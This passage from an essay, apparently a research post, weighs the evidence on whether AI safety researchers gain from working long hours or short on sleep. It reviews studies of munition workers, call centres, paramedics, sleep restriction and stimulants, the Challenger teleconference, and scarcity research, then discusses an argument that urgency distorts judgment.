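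Some effects may come sooner. *Long working hours and risk of cardiovascular outcomes and diabetes type II*, a German study, found that arteries stiffened within five years in people who worked 55 hours or more a week, although too few of them became ill to show an effect on disease. A Korean study found that people's weekly hours had risen just before a heart attack or similar event, so the ten-year delay may not apply to someone who already has heart disease. Depression can also begin early. Virtanen and Kivimäki report that long hours raised the odds of depressive symptoms by 50% in Asian studies and 11% in European ones, but not in North American ones.

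A researcher may also sprint for much longer than she planned. If she commits to three years of 60-hour weeks and renews the commitment three times because AI still seems three years away, she will have worked those hours for 12 years. By then the ten-year delay will have passed, and a 33% higher risk of stroke may matter much more at her age than it did when she started.

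## What long hours do to output

The break-even model depended on how much more work a sprinter gets done, and it assumed gains of 10%, 30% and 50%. Economists have measured the actual gain in a few jobs where output is easy to count, such as making shells and answering telephones.

Evidence that people slow down after 40 or 50 hours a week doesn't show that they would get as much done in a shorter week, because slower hours can still add to the total. Suppose an engineer finishes 40 tasks in a 40-hour week and 52 in a 60-hour week. The extra 20 hours add only 12 tasks, but she still finishes 30% more. If she keeps adding hours, she will reach a point where the next one adds nothing. Beyond that, each extra hour reduces her total, because tiredness slows her other hours too.

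The better studies look for these points by following the same people through short and long weeks, and by using cases where someone else set the hours. Comparing people who work long hours with people who don't works poorly, because an ambitious person may work longer and also be more talented, while a slow one may stay late to finish what colleagues finished by five.

### The shell factories

When war broke out in 1914, the British government suspended its limits on working hours in munitions factories. Men there commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, and a few worked more than 100. The government then asked a committee to study the workers' health and efficiency, and the committee's investigators copied hours and output from the factories' wage records. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed these figures.

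His main data cover four groups at one large factory in about 1916: 100 women turning fuze bodies, 40 women milling screw threads, 56 men sizing fuze bodies and 15 youths boring caps. He had 122 weekly observations, each giving a group's output and average hours, which ranged from 24 to 72.5. Hours varied with the army's demand for shells, holidays, illness and shortages of material, so the workers' preferences explain little of the variation.

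Output rose in proportion to hours worked up to about 49 hours a week. After that each hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. On Pencavel's curve, a week of *H* hours, where *H* is at least 49, produces 126.1(*H* − 49) − 4.53(*H* − 49)² more than a 49-hour week, in units of the investigators' output index. The first term is what the extra hours would add if nobody slowed down, and the second is the loss from slowing down, which grows with the square of the extra hours. At 60 hours the terms are 1,387 and 548, so the slowdown removes about 40% of what the last 11 hours would have added.

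| Hours worked in the week | Output (40 hours = 100) | Yield of the next hour, compared with an hour below 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100% |
| 50 | 124 | 93% |
| 55 | 133 | 57% |
| 60 | 138 | 21% |
| 63 | 139 | about zero |
| 70 | 134 | negative |

These index numbers are approximate, because they combine the curve with the average output of the shorter weeks. By these numbers, going from 40 hours to 60 raises output by about 38% for 50% more time. Going from 50 to 60 adds only 11%, and working beyond 60 adds almost nothing.

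Few observations lay beyond the peak, so the fall in output at 70 hours is less certain than the flattening before it. Pencavel preferred the more cautious conclusion that output hardly changes as hours rise above 60.

These figures support Shlegeris's argument about the candidate who must work 60 hours to be hired. At 60 hours, munition workers produced a little over 90% as much per hour as at 35, far above the 58% break-even point. The figures also contradict the claim that people get "dumb fast after hour 40", at least for workers turning fuze bodies.

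The hours in the table exclude meals, absences, and time spent setting up and cleaning. In one workshop, a 12-hour shift included 10.5 hours of work. With breaks of the same length, a 72-hour 996 schedule includes 63 hours of work, which is about where munitions output peaked. A person who works all 72 hours, or who answers messages through lunch, works more than that.

### A straight line, and a tired afternoon

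A second set of records suggests that the threshold varies with the job. It covers 43 women who cut the ends off rough shell forgings, which people in the trade generally considered the hardest job in shell-making. The women averaged between 25 and 63 hours a week, and their output rose with hours almost in a straight line over the whole range. By that line, a woman working 60 hours made about 43% more shells than one working 40.

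This comparison is between different women, and the strongest may have worked the longest weeks. Most of the women worked less than 49 hours a week, so the line is weak evidence of what happens near its upper end.

In records from the same kind of work, the number of shells made per hour rose for the first four to six hours of a shift and then declined. By one of Pencavel's fitted curves, hourly output was almost a quarter lower at the end of a ten-and-a-half-hour day than at its peak. But the women were still making shells in the last hour, so sending them home early would have reduced the day's total.

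### A day off

For the same total weekly hours, the four groups produced about 10% less when they worked all seven days than when they took Sunday off. With this effect included, Pencavel's estimates imply that a 60-hour week yields about 47% more output than a 40-hour week if the hours are spread over six days, but only about 30% more if they are spread over seven. Mowshowitz might have got more done by working the same hours over six days instead of seven.

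Pencavel's reported coefficients also imply that 70 hours over seven days produced about 11% more than 48 hours over six, a small gain for 46% more hours. This contradicts his statement that the 48-hour week produced slightly more.

A long week can also reduce what people produce in the next one. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, a follow-up study of munition workers, Pencavel (2016) examined output together with hours in adjacent weeks and argued that a long week leaves too little time to recover. If he is right, someone who finishes a third more by working 60 hours one week may get less done the next, and a year of such weeks would yield less than 52 times the first. The 38% figure may already include some of this loss, since long weeks in wartime often followed other long weeks.

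The data may make long hours look better than they were. Workers who fell ill dropped out of the figures, so the curve describes those who could tolerate the hours. The army badly needed the shells, so workers may also have pushed through fatigue that would have slowed them in peacetime. Shell counts also leave out injuries. Pencavel cites a later study of more than 10,000 American workers in which those who worked at least 60 hours a week had a 23% higher injury rate.

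### Why a shorter week can cost nothing

Some employers have cut hours and seen no fall in output. In 1893 William Mather reduced the week at his Salford Iron Works from 53 hours to 48 and called it a success, though most private employers doubted him. Based on the munition curve, his output should have fallen by about 8%.

Firms that shorten hours may become more productive because managers change other things at the same time. *Working Hours and Productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017) reviews studies of French firms that joined a scheme to shorten working time. The firms became more productive, but the gain came from reorganising the work. A trial of a shorter week may therefore measure the effect of changes such as cancelling useless meetings, which managers could make without cutting hours. A research team that wants more output could make those changes first and then decide about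 hours.

Shorter hours can also make work worse. Collewet and Sauermann mention a study in which the quality of nursing fell after laws limited nurses' overtime. Changes in how employers used permanent and temporary staff can explain the fall. A safety team faces a similar problem if only one person understands an experiment, because a rested replacement may do worse than that person would when tired.

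### The call centre

The munition result also appears in modern service work, in a milder form and at much shorter weekly hours. Collewet and Sauermann followed 332 agents at a Dutch mobile phone company's call centre from mid-2008 to the start of 2010. A planning department set the agents' schedules from forecasts of call volume, so an agent's hours on a given day depended little on how she felt. The researchers compared each agent's longer days with her shorter ones, controlling for date, time of day and team.

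When an agent's time on calls rose by 10%, she handled about 9% more calls. Each call took slightly longer, but the quality of her work improved a little. Customers were less likely to ring back within a week, and she needed to make fewer follow-up calls. Some of the slowdown may therefore have come from agents taking extra care.

There is no good reason to assume that this relation holds at much longer hours, where it would imply that a 60-hour week yields about 45% more than a 40-hour one. The agents averaged less than 18 hours of calls a week, and only seven of the 8,641 weekly records round to 40 hours or more. Management preferred part-time contracts because it expected full-time agents to be less productive.

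The slowdown disappeared when Collewet and Sauermann counted all the time an agent spent at the workplace, including breaks and training. They regard that measure as misleading, because it counts rest as work and so hides fatigue. It is still useful to someone deciding when to go home, because a researcher can control how long she stays in the office more easily than how much of that time she spends thinking. A longer day with proper breaks may be less wasteful than the slowdown suggests.

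Agents in their first year slowed down more than experienced ones. Over a whole week, the slowdown seemed to come entirely from the newcomers. Experienced agents may have learned to recover overnight, or those who tired easily may have quit. Agents also slowed down more when they worked longer than scheduled. This suggests that a planned long day is easier to get through than one extended by an unexpected problem, as often happens before a launch.

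### The end of a 24-hour shift

Working 60 hours in six days is different from working through the night. *The Effect of Shift Structure on Performance* (Brachet, David and Drechsler, 2012) studied overnight work using about 743,000 emergency calls attended by 2,381 paramedics in Mississippi. More than 93% of the emergency staff worked both short shifts, of up to 12 hours, and long ones, which often lasted about 24, so the study could compare how the same paramedic performed after midnight near the end of a long shift and during a short one.

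Brachet and colleagues also had to allow for differences between accidents at two in the morning and accidents at noon, so they compared how much each paramedic's performance changed after midnight on long and short shifts. On trauma calls before midnight, a paramedic got patients to hospital about a minute faster on her long shifts than on her short ones. After midnight, she was about 1.3 minutes slower on the long shifts. The effect they report is the total change, roughly 2.3 minutes. They think fatigue is likely the main cause, though some of the delay may come from waking up, since paramedics on long shifts may sleep between calls.

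On medical calls, such as heart attacks, the corresponding change was only 0.8 minutes, and most of it came from paramedics being faster earlier in the long shift. After midnight, a paramedic took about eight seconds longer on a long shift than on a short one.

Trauma patients also received about 8.5% fewer procedures at the end of long shifts, and each procedure took about 24 seconds longer, measured the same way. Brachet and colleagues suggest that the effects on procedures were larger for trauma because paramedics have more discretion in treating it, while their training prescribes specific responses to most medical emergencies. If that is right, a tired researcher may follow a written test plan nearly as well as usual but do noticeably worse when a result surprises her.

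These estimates are less certain than one might expect from the number of calls. The records did not list shifts, so the researchers assumed that a new one began after any gap of at least ten hours between a paramedic's calls. When they matched long and short shifts that followed similar periods off duty, the delay remained but the reduction in procedures disappeared. Their estimate that the slower care could raise deaths within 30 days by 0.76% is a projection from these effects.

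The paramedics also had time to recover. People who work 24-hour shifts often get two or three days off afterwards. Someone who works through Thursday night and comes in at nine on Friday gets no such rest, and the study can't show how much worse she would do.

### When employers reward the hours

Consulting is more like research than turning fuze bodies is, but its output is much harder to count. *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image*, a study by the organisational researcher Erin Reid, draws on 115 interviews, performance evaluations and turnover data from a consulting firm. The firm expected its staff to put clients first, travel at short notice and work around 80 hours a week.

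Some consultants only appeared to work 80-hour weeks. Boston University's *How Some Men in Business “Pass” as Ideal Workers* describes how they worked 50 or 60 hours, chose local clients to avoid travel, and spent time with their families without telling the firm. They received the same excellent reviews and promotions as people who really worked 80 hours. ABA Journal's *Can workers get glowing reviews by 'passing' as workaholics?* reports that 31% of the men and 11% of the women managed this.

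The last 20 or 30 hours may have produced nothing the firm valued. But the consultants who passed may have been unusually efficient, and some of the hours they saved would otherwise have been spent flying. Their managers may also have been unable to see what the extra hours produced. Reid's evidence is about how the firm judged people, so telling these explanations apart would require a separate measure of the quality of the consultants' advice.

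The study is more informative about pay and promotion, which people often cite as evidence that long hours work. Consultants who openly asked for shorter hours got lower pay and fewer promotions, but those who secretly worked less did as well as those who worked long hours. The firm was rewarding a signal of commitment, so someone who saw only its payroll and official schedules could wrongly conclude that the people with the longest hours produced the most. Boston University reports that one man received a poor evaluation for arriving at 8:30, half an hour late, during a stretch when colleagues met every night from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m.

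Rewards for long hours can still reflect real value. A client with an emergency may value someone who always answers the phone, even if she finishes no more work in total. People who get more out of a long day may also choose to work more of them. Either would link longer hours to promotion, but neither would mean that another researcher who added 20 hours could expect the same benefit.

### How much a 60-hour week adds

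Of the records discussed here, only the munition records follow the same groups through many weeks both below and well above 49 hours. In estimates from these records, output is about 27% to 47% higher in a 60-hour week than in a 40-hour week, depending on how the curve is fitted and whether people work on Sundays. Other research makes it plausible that output rises by a smaller percentage than hours. Most of the industry-level studies that Collewet and Sauermann review find this, though firm-level studies tend to find that output rises roughly in proportion to hours.

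The economist Edward Denison was more pessimistic. In 1962 he guessed that a 10% cut in hours would reduce output by 6% when people worked 40 hours a week, and not at all when they worked 49. If the effect fades evenly between those points, going from 40 hours to 60 adds only about 6% to output. This was a conjecture about the whole economy, and Pencavel's data show a stronger effect of hours at 40, but it shows how low informed estimates have gone.

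Research could fall outside either figure. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 15 of them on meetings and administration, which don't increase when she works longer. If she works 20 more hours, her research time rises from 25 hours to 45, or by 80%. If the added hours are three quarters as productive as the first 25, roughly as in the munition data, she gets 60% more research done. This is the best argument for long hours, and it is strongest for managers, whose calendars are full during the day.

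Suppose a researcher's progress depends on hard thinking, and she already does as much of it as she can do well, which is 20 hours a week. Longer hours let her tidy her code, answer messages and run more experiments. Her output rises if she was short of time for those tasks, but it may not rise at all if she was short of ideas, and the extra experiments then give her more results to interpret while tired.

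A researcher who goes from 40 hours a week to 60 might therefore raise her output by anywhere from almost nothing to about 45%, and possibly more if fixed duties take up much of her normal week. The gain is probably in the upper half of that range for well-specified engineering, and in the lower half for choosing problems or judging doubtful results. This split is a judgment, because no study measures how the output of AI safety research changes with hours.

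Mistakes would reduce the gain further. If a tenth of the longer week's output were useless, a 38% gain would shrink to 24%.

In the break-even model, if burnout is permanent and sprinting raises output by the measured 27% to 47%, sprinting produces more only if the researcher expects her work to matter for less than about 11 to 20 months. If she already works 50 hours a week, ten more would add perhaps 11% to 15%, and the limit would fall to about four to six months at the model's burnout rates, though such a small increase in hours might also raise her risk of burnout by less. The munition data don't support going from 60 hours to 70.

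| Setting | Hours range | Measured effect | Main weakness | Relevance to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition workers, four groups | 24 to 72.5 a week | Proportional to about 49 hours, peak near 63; 60 hours yields 27% to 47% more than 40 | Few observations, wartime conditions | Best evidence on very long weeks, but manual work |
| Women cutting shell forgings | 25 to 63 a week | Close to a straight line; 60 hours yields about 43% more than 40 | Compares different women, few at long hours | Shows that the threshold depends on the job |
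| Call-centre agents | Average of 18 hours of calls a week, almost never 40 | 10% more time on calls yields about 9% more calls, with slightly better quality | Says nothing direct about 60-hour weeks | Desk work, but short tasks with quick feedback |
| Paramedics | Shifts up to 12 hours against about 24 | After midnight, 2.3 minutes' relative delay on trauma calls and 0.8 on medical calls | Shift lengths inferred from gaps between calls | Bears on all-night work, especially when it needs discretion |
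| Consultants | 50 to 60 a week against 80 | Similar reviews and promotions | Measures managers' opinions, not output | Closest kind of work, weakest measure of output |

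## What lost sleep does to judgment

Even a 63-hour week in a shell factory left time for a full night in bed, but much longer weeks cut into sleep. Short nights can slow a researcher down, and they may also impair her judgment, including her judgment of how tired she is. That would make it harder for her to tell whether the added hours make up for the slower work.

### Two weeks of short nights

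In *Sleep debt*, Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges (2003) describe an experiment in which healthy adults lived in a laboratory for 20 days. After three nights with eight hours in bed, the researchers randomly assigned 13 of them to four hours a night for two weeks, 13 to six and nine to eight. Every two hours during the day, the participants took a ten-minute attention test in which they had to react as soon as a signal appeared. The researchers counted lapses, defined as reactions that took more than half a second.

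Lapses increased over the two weeks in both short-sleep groups, and more with four hours a night than with six. The group with eight hours barely changed. By the end, people on six hours were doing about as badly as people in a companion experiment who had missed one whole night of sleep, and people on four hours were close to the level of those who had missed two.

In a statistical model of the results, lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who is up for 18 hours a day exceeds that by about 2.2 hours, so after 11 days she has built up about 24 extra hours, the same as a person who skips a night. People with six hours in bed slept for about 5.5, and people with eight slept for about 6.7, so the difference between a serious deficit and almost none was roughly an hour and a quarter of sleep a night.

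The participants did not notice most of this decline. They felt sleepier in the first few days, but their ratings hardly rose after that while their lapses kept increasing, and the ratings did not reliably distinguish people on four hours of sleep from people on six. The system that makes people feel sleepy may adapt to short nights while attention does not. Brain activity used as a marker of sleepiness also did not track the amount of lost sleep, though Van Dongen and colleagues recorded it in only six people per group.

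Some people tolerate short nights better than others. *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard et al., 2004) found that vulnerability to sleep loss behaves like a stable trait. But *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness in sleep deprivation* (Leproult et al., 2003) found that how alert people felt was unrelated to how alert they were on tests. A researcher who says she is fine on six hours may be right, but feeling fine is poor evidence for it. She would learn more by taking a daily reaction test during a week of full nights and then during a month of short ones.

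### How long recovery takes

People often plan to catch up on sleep after a deadline. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues, 2003) tested how well this works on 66 volunteers with commercial drivers' licences. The volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for a week, then eight hours a night for three nights.

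The three-hour group got worse all week. The five- and seven-hour groups slowed down and then seemed to level off, which is more encouraging than the steady decline in the longer experiment. But three nights of eight hours did not bring any of the short-sleep groups back to their original speed, not even the seven-hour group, although it did not have more lapses.

Only the three-hour group reported feeling sleepier during the week. After the recovery nights, they rated themselves as alert as they had at the start, but they were still slower. The five-hour group slowed down and lapsed more often but didn't report feeling sleepier. A researcher who rests until she feels normal may therefore go back to work too soon.

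One long night's sleep does not fully make up for a working week of short nights. Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues gave people five nights of four hours in bed, then one night of up to ten. Afterwards, they still had some deficits in attention and more fatigue. *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep deficiency and recovery periods* reports that a full week of recovery after a longer period of short nights restored reaction times but only part of the lost accuracy.

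People recover faster from one missed night than from weeks of short sleep. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours, then slept for up to three hours the next night and up to eight the night after. Their reaction times recovered after the first night of sleep, but they still made more errors than usual. After the second, everything the researchers measured was back to normal. One sleepless night before a fixed deadline may therefore do less lasting damage than a month of six-hour nights, provided the person sleeps properly afterwards and makes no important decisions before then.

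### From attention to judgment

Reacting to a signal is a very different task from deciding whether an experiment has failed. In 2010, Julian Lim and David Dinges combined studies of short-term sleep deprivation and found the largest effects on simple attention and little effect on the accuracy of reasoning. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* likewise reports that studies of logical reasoning and complex decisions have typically found minimal effects.

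Yvonne Harrison and James Horne argued in a 2000 review that tired people often do well on tasks with familiar rules, such as logic tests, but struggle with tasks that require them to handle surprises, revise a plan or come up with something new. Much of AI safety research is work of the second kind.

In one gambling task, players choose cards from several decks and must learn from their wins and losses which decks pay off in the long run. Sleep-deprived players learn this less well, as do people with damage to a part of the brain important for memory. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* suggests that both groups have trouble connecting a choice to its outcome. A sleep-deprived person could therefore reason correctly from the facts in front of her and still repeat a choice that had already gone badly.

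In 2015, Paul Whitney and colleagues studied a related failure they called feedback blunting. People learned which signals to respond to, and then the researchers reversed the rule without warning. Rested people adjusted, but people who had gone without sleep had great difficulty doing so. Sleep-deprived people in this kind of experiment also show a weaker physical response to the outcomes of their choices, measured by the sweat on their skin. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people were especially bad at using negative feedback, starting only eight hours into the deprivation.

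Sleeping too little may produce a milder version of this effect. In *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, people on restricted sleep favored immediate rewards and made less use of results from many trials. A researcher who did the same might put too much weight on last night's promising run and too little on the six failures before it.

Salamon thought AI safety needed people who would notice when a project no longer made sense, and these findings suggest that tired people are worse at that. But the tasks in these studies lasted minutes and had small stakes. A researcher has colleagues, written results and weeks to change her mind, any of which might make up for a morning of poor judgment.

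### Tired programmers

The experiment closest to technical safety work is *Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018). The researchers gave 45 computer science undergraduates in Italy 90 minutes, starting at nine in the morning, to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin, a children's word game. Twenty-three of the students had agreed to stay awake the night before. The researchers dropped eight of these from the main comparison based on a reaction test that checked whether they had gone without sleep.

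The rested students' programs passed about 29% of the automatic checks on average, compared with about 14% for the tired students' programs. Including the eight students made little difference. Tired students also spent more of their editing fixing slips such as misspelled names. They seemed to do less work and to stick less closely to the testing method they had been taught, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

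The students chose their own groups, so the halving may not be due to sleep alone. The two groups had similar skills beforehand, which makes a large difference in ability less likely. Half of the tired students in the main comparison reported being awake for 18 hours or less, which would mean they got up at three in the afternoon or later the day before and missed less sleep than "a night without sleep" suggests. Experienced engineers might also cope better than students whose programs failed most of the checks even when rested.

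Suppose an engineer loses half her output the day after a sleepless night. If she works eight hours overnight at three quarters of her usual rate, she gains six normal hours of work. She then loses four the next day, for a net gain of two hours before accounting for mistakes. This may be worth it if her deadline is at nine in the morning, but it makes little sense if the deadline is a week away.

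Someone who sleeps six hours a night instead of eight, and works 12 hours a day instead of ten, gets less done only if her average hourly output falls by more than a sixth. No experiment has measured how much useful research people do per hour on six hours' sleep, so a loss of that size is possible but unproven.

### Doctors on shorter shifts

Hospitals have tested whether less tiring schedules prevent mistakes in real work, with conflicting results. In 2004, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported that first-year trainee doctors in intensive care made fewer serious errors when they worked fewer hours and no shifts of 24 hours or more. Two large American trials, FIRST in surgery and iCOMPARE in internal medicine, later compared strict limits on shift length with more flexible rules, and neither found that the strict limits clearly benefited patients. In 2020, Landrigan and colleagues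 published ROSTERS, a trial in children's intensive care units, in which trainee doctors made more serious errors on the schedule without the very long shifts.

FIRST and iCOMPARE are weaker tests of the effects of lost sleep than they may seem. Programs in both trials kept the usual limit of 80 hours a week, whichever shift rules they followed, so the trials mainly tested how to divide those hours. A doctor who works through one night may catch up on sleep the next.

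Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, in which a doctor passes her patients to a colleague who knows less about them. Suppose one doctor makes six errors in a 24-hour shift, and two fresher doctors who split it make four between them. Splitting the shift is still better for patients if the extra handover causes one error, but worse if it causes three.

Workload probably matters even more in ROSTERS. If a hospital shortens shifts without hiring enough people, each doctor on duty has more patients. This happened at some of the hospitals in the trial, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor. So the result does not show that tired doctors are safer. An AI company that sent its model testers home earlier, but kept the same launch date and number of testers, could also see more errors because each tester would have more to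 do per hour.

### Working harder on stimulants

Some people try to keep going with prescription stimulants. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the researchers running the sessions knew which pill was which. In each session, the participants solved puzzles by picking the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

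Participants worked harder on the drugs than on the placebo. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle, which had a four-minute limit, and moved items in and out more often. Dextroamphetamine had similar effects, but the increases on modafinil could have been due to chance. On all three drugs, each move achieved less. Participants were about as likely to find the best answer as on the placebo, and the total value of the items they chose was slightly lower on average.

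The drugs seemed to make participants search more randomly. Those who made better-than-average moves on the placebo tended to make worse-than-average moves on the drugs. This is discouraging for strong researchers who hope a pill will improve their work, although the puzzles are much simpler than research.

Bowman and colleagues did not test sleep-deprived people, and a stimulant might well help someone who would otherwise nod off. But it may also improve how they feel more than how they perform. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports that the drug did not improve thinking but did increase wellbeing. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* describes a study in which pilots who stayed awake for 37 hours rated themselves more alert and confident on modafinil. Tired people already misjudge their own condition, so feeling more confident is not a reason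 to trust them with a launch decision.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had warned in a teleconference that the weather was too cold to launch. Their managers first supported them, then reversed their position, and the launch went ahead.

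The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed how the people in the teleconference had slept. NASA had called off a launch attempt earlier that day, so some key managers had slept very little the night before, or had got up so early that they had been awake and on duty for a very long time. An appendix to the Commission's report suggests that irregular hours and lack of sleep may have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the teleconference.

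The Commission avoided any specific conclusion about how lost sleep affected the managers' judgment. It did find that the people who decided to launch lacked crucial information, including the fact that Thiokol's engineers still objected after their managers had changed position. Tired managers may be slower to ask whether anyone still disagrees, and more willing to accept an answer that lets the launch proceed. But even well-rested managers would not have known about objections that nobody passed on. The managers at the time were also under pressure to launch.

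An incident three weeks earlier is better evidence of what fatigue can do. Operators preparing another shuttle misread error messages from a faulty switch and pressed "Continue", which drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the fuel tank. Nobody realised what had happened until a low temperature reading stopped the countdown 31 seconds before liftoff. The operators were 11 hours into their third 12-hour night shift in a row. The contractor's investigators named fatigue as a major factor, along with a badly designed display, poor communication, and too little training and staff.

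Overtime at the launch site was often extreme that winter, although the Commission concluded that work there had not contributed to the Challenger accident. One team leader worked 96.5 hours in one week and 94 in the next. When investigators asked how the contractor Lockheed kept people from working dangerously long hours, a manager said that overtime was mostly voluntary, that supervisors watched for problems, and that "the people are not bashful; they get tired". Relying on workers to speak up is a poor safeguard because, as the sleep experiments show, people may stop noticing how tired they are after a few days.

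Fixed limits had mixed results. Lockheed and Thiokol both required a director's approval for more than 20 hours of overtime a week, but Thiokol's 429 employees at the site still went over that limit 480 times in 18 weeks. Thiokol also required a vice president's approval before anyone worked more than 13 days in a row. In the sample investigators examined, runs of more than 12 days were much rarer at Thiokol than shorter ones, and the Presidential Commission thought the rule might be the reason. Lockheed had no such formal rule, and one of its electricians worked 50 night shifts in a row.

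## Whether a sense of emergency distorts decisions

A researcher who sleeps eight hours a night may still judge badly if she feels that everything depends on the next few months. In June 2026, Elias Schmied made a case against extreme effort that doesn't rely on burnout or tiredness. His post, *A simple argument for trying less hard*, has four steps:

1. People who try to improve the long-term future can't be sure whether their work helps or harms.
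2. They should therefore guard their judgment carefully, so that they don't do more harm than good.
3. Trying very hard biases their reasoning about their own work and leaves them less slack to reflect on it.
4. So, other things equal, they should try less hard.

Salamon's second principle concerns people who don't know what would solve a problem. Schmied's first step is more worrying, because working harder on a harmful project makes things worse. A badly written AI law could increase the danger, and campaigners could turn the public against their cause. Weak safety research could reassure a company that ought to be worried, and good research could make models more capable. Efforts to control AI systems might make future systems hostile, or wrong them if they turn out to matter morally. Schmied doubts several of these worries but thinks people can't ignore them. He quotes Holden Karnofsky,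 a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thinks the odds that his work does good are "worse than 51/49" but still considers AI safety a great cause.

Schmied doesn't say how much less hard people should try. He admits that he doesn't know how hard they try now and that the arguments for trying harder might outweigh his. One commenter found the argument "obviously correct in retrospect" but disliked the wording, because examining one's own direction is also hard work. The commenter suggested that people should push less hard in a direction they have already settled on. Under that advice, a researcher could spend every Friday looking for reasons to abandon her project and still work 60 hours a week. Schmied was also unhappy with his framing, but he doubted that consciously trying to be objective would be enough.

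### How much distortion would matter

The third step most needs evidence. Even if it is true, the conclusion follows only if the harm from the distortion outweighs the benefit of the extra work.

Suppose a researcher's project has a chance *p* of doing one unit of good for each unit of work, and otherwise does one unit of harm. Its expected value per unit of work is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. At 51%, that is only 0.02. Suppose overtime raises her output by 38%, as in the munition factories, but makes her worse at choosing projects. If she starts with a 51% chance of picking a helpful one, overtime reduces her total expected value once that chance falls below about 50.7%. If she starts at 90%, the chance has to fall below about 79%. Schmied's argument is therefore strong for someone who shares Karnofsky's doubts, but much weaker for an engineer who has good reason to think her tool helps.

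At 51%, overtime is also worth very little. Raising the chance to 52% would double the expected value of everything she does, so an afternoon checking her direction could easily be worth more than a month of late nights. This supports the commenter's version of the advice more than it supports a general call to relax.

Psychologists can at best find out whether and when pressure tends to narrow people's thinking. No experiment could detect a change of a third of a percentage point in somebody's strategic judgment. Schmied cites no studies for his claim that people bend the evidence more as they push harder toward a goal. A footnote calls the claim well known in psychology and adds that Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 wrote the sentence. Schmied also speculates that the brain may treat wanting something and expecting it as nearly the same thing. One reader replied that he could easily tell them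 apart, because he believes things that are already true and the things he wants are not.

### Having too little

Schmied's third step includes a point about slack that resembles the scarcity hypothesis, which holds that people who are short of money or time concentrate on the shortage and neglect other things. In *An exercise in self-replication*, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir describe the games they used to test this in 2012. In one, players shot at blueberries with either a small budget of shots (the "poor") or a large one (the "rich"). Poor players aimed for longer and scored more points per shot. But when players could borrow shots from later rounds at 100% interest, poor players borrowed a larger share of their budget than rich players did, and they did worse than poor players who couldn't borrow. The researchers concluded that scarcity makes people focus on the present task and neglect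 the future.

Other games made time scarce. Players had either 15 or 50 seconds a round to guess popular answers to survey questions, and those with 15 seconds also borrowed too much time. In another version, some players could see a preview of the next question, which helped those with plenty of time but not those in a hurry.

Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, studied how worrying about money affects thinking. They asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall how they would handle problems such as a car repair. When the repair cost $150, poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well on tests of reasoning and self-control. When it cost $1,500, the poorer shoppers did worse and the richer ones were unaffected. They also tested sugarcane farmers in India, who are short of money before the harvest and better off after it. The farmers averaged 4.35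 out of ten on a reasoning test before the harvest and 5.45 after it. Worrying about human extinction might affect people's thinking in a similar way.

Attempts to repeat this research have had mixed results. Camerer and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, retested the first significant result in each of 21 papers. The result from the 2012 scarcity paper, that poor players were mentally tired after a word game, did not replicate. Shah and colleagues then repeated all five of their experiments with far more people. Nine of their 13 analyses gave the same result, two pointed the same way but were much weaker, and two failed. The tiredness result reversed, with poor players doing slightly better. The finding on excessive borrowing held up well. In the game with survey questions, players short of time borrowed 29% of their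 budget, while the others borrowed 8%.

The wider scarcity literature replicated less well. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value* (2021), O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues repeated 20 scarcity studies online, and four gave significant results. Three of those four made people feel short of money and then gave them a financial or consumer decision. The team found little sign that reminders of scarcity impair thinking in general. In *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022), the team acknowledged that two of the original 20 results had not been significant either, and withdrew and redid one replication because its materials differed from the original study's. Shah and his co-authors had also found errors in the analysis of two replications, but correcting them barely changed the estimates. In *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with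 an empirical audit* (2023), Shah and his co-authors still objected to the team's account of the field.

*Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* reports that thinking about urgent financial needs lowered Chinese villagers' reasoning scores from 61.5% to 54.6% in Yunnan but made no meaningful difference in Shaanxi. This suggests that the effect may depend on who is tested.

The most damaging criticism is about how to interpret the successful replications. In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) reanalysed the blueberry game. Players could borrow only after using up their shots for a round, which happened in 45% of rounds for poor players and 2% for rich players. When it happened, poor players borrowed 69% of the time, while the few rich players affected always borrowed. Poor players seem to have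 borrowed more because they faced the choice more often, not because they were more careless about the future.

To test this, the researchers designed a game in which every player got the same ten offers to trade shots for insurance against later losses. Eight offers were good value and two were scams. Poor and rich players bought about the same number of good policies, but poor players bought fewer scams.

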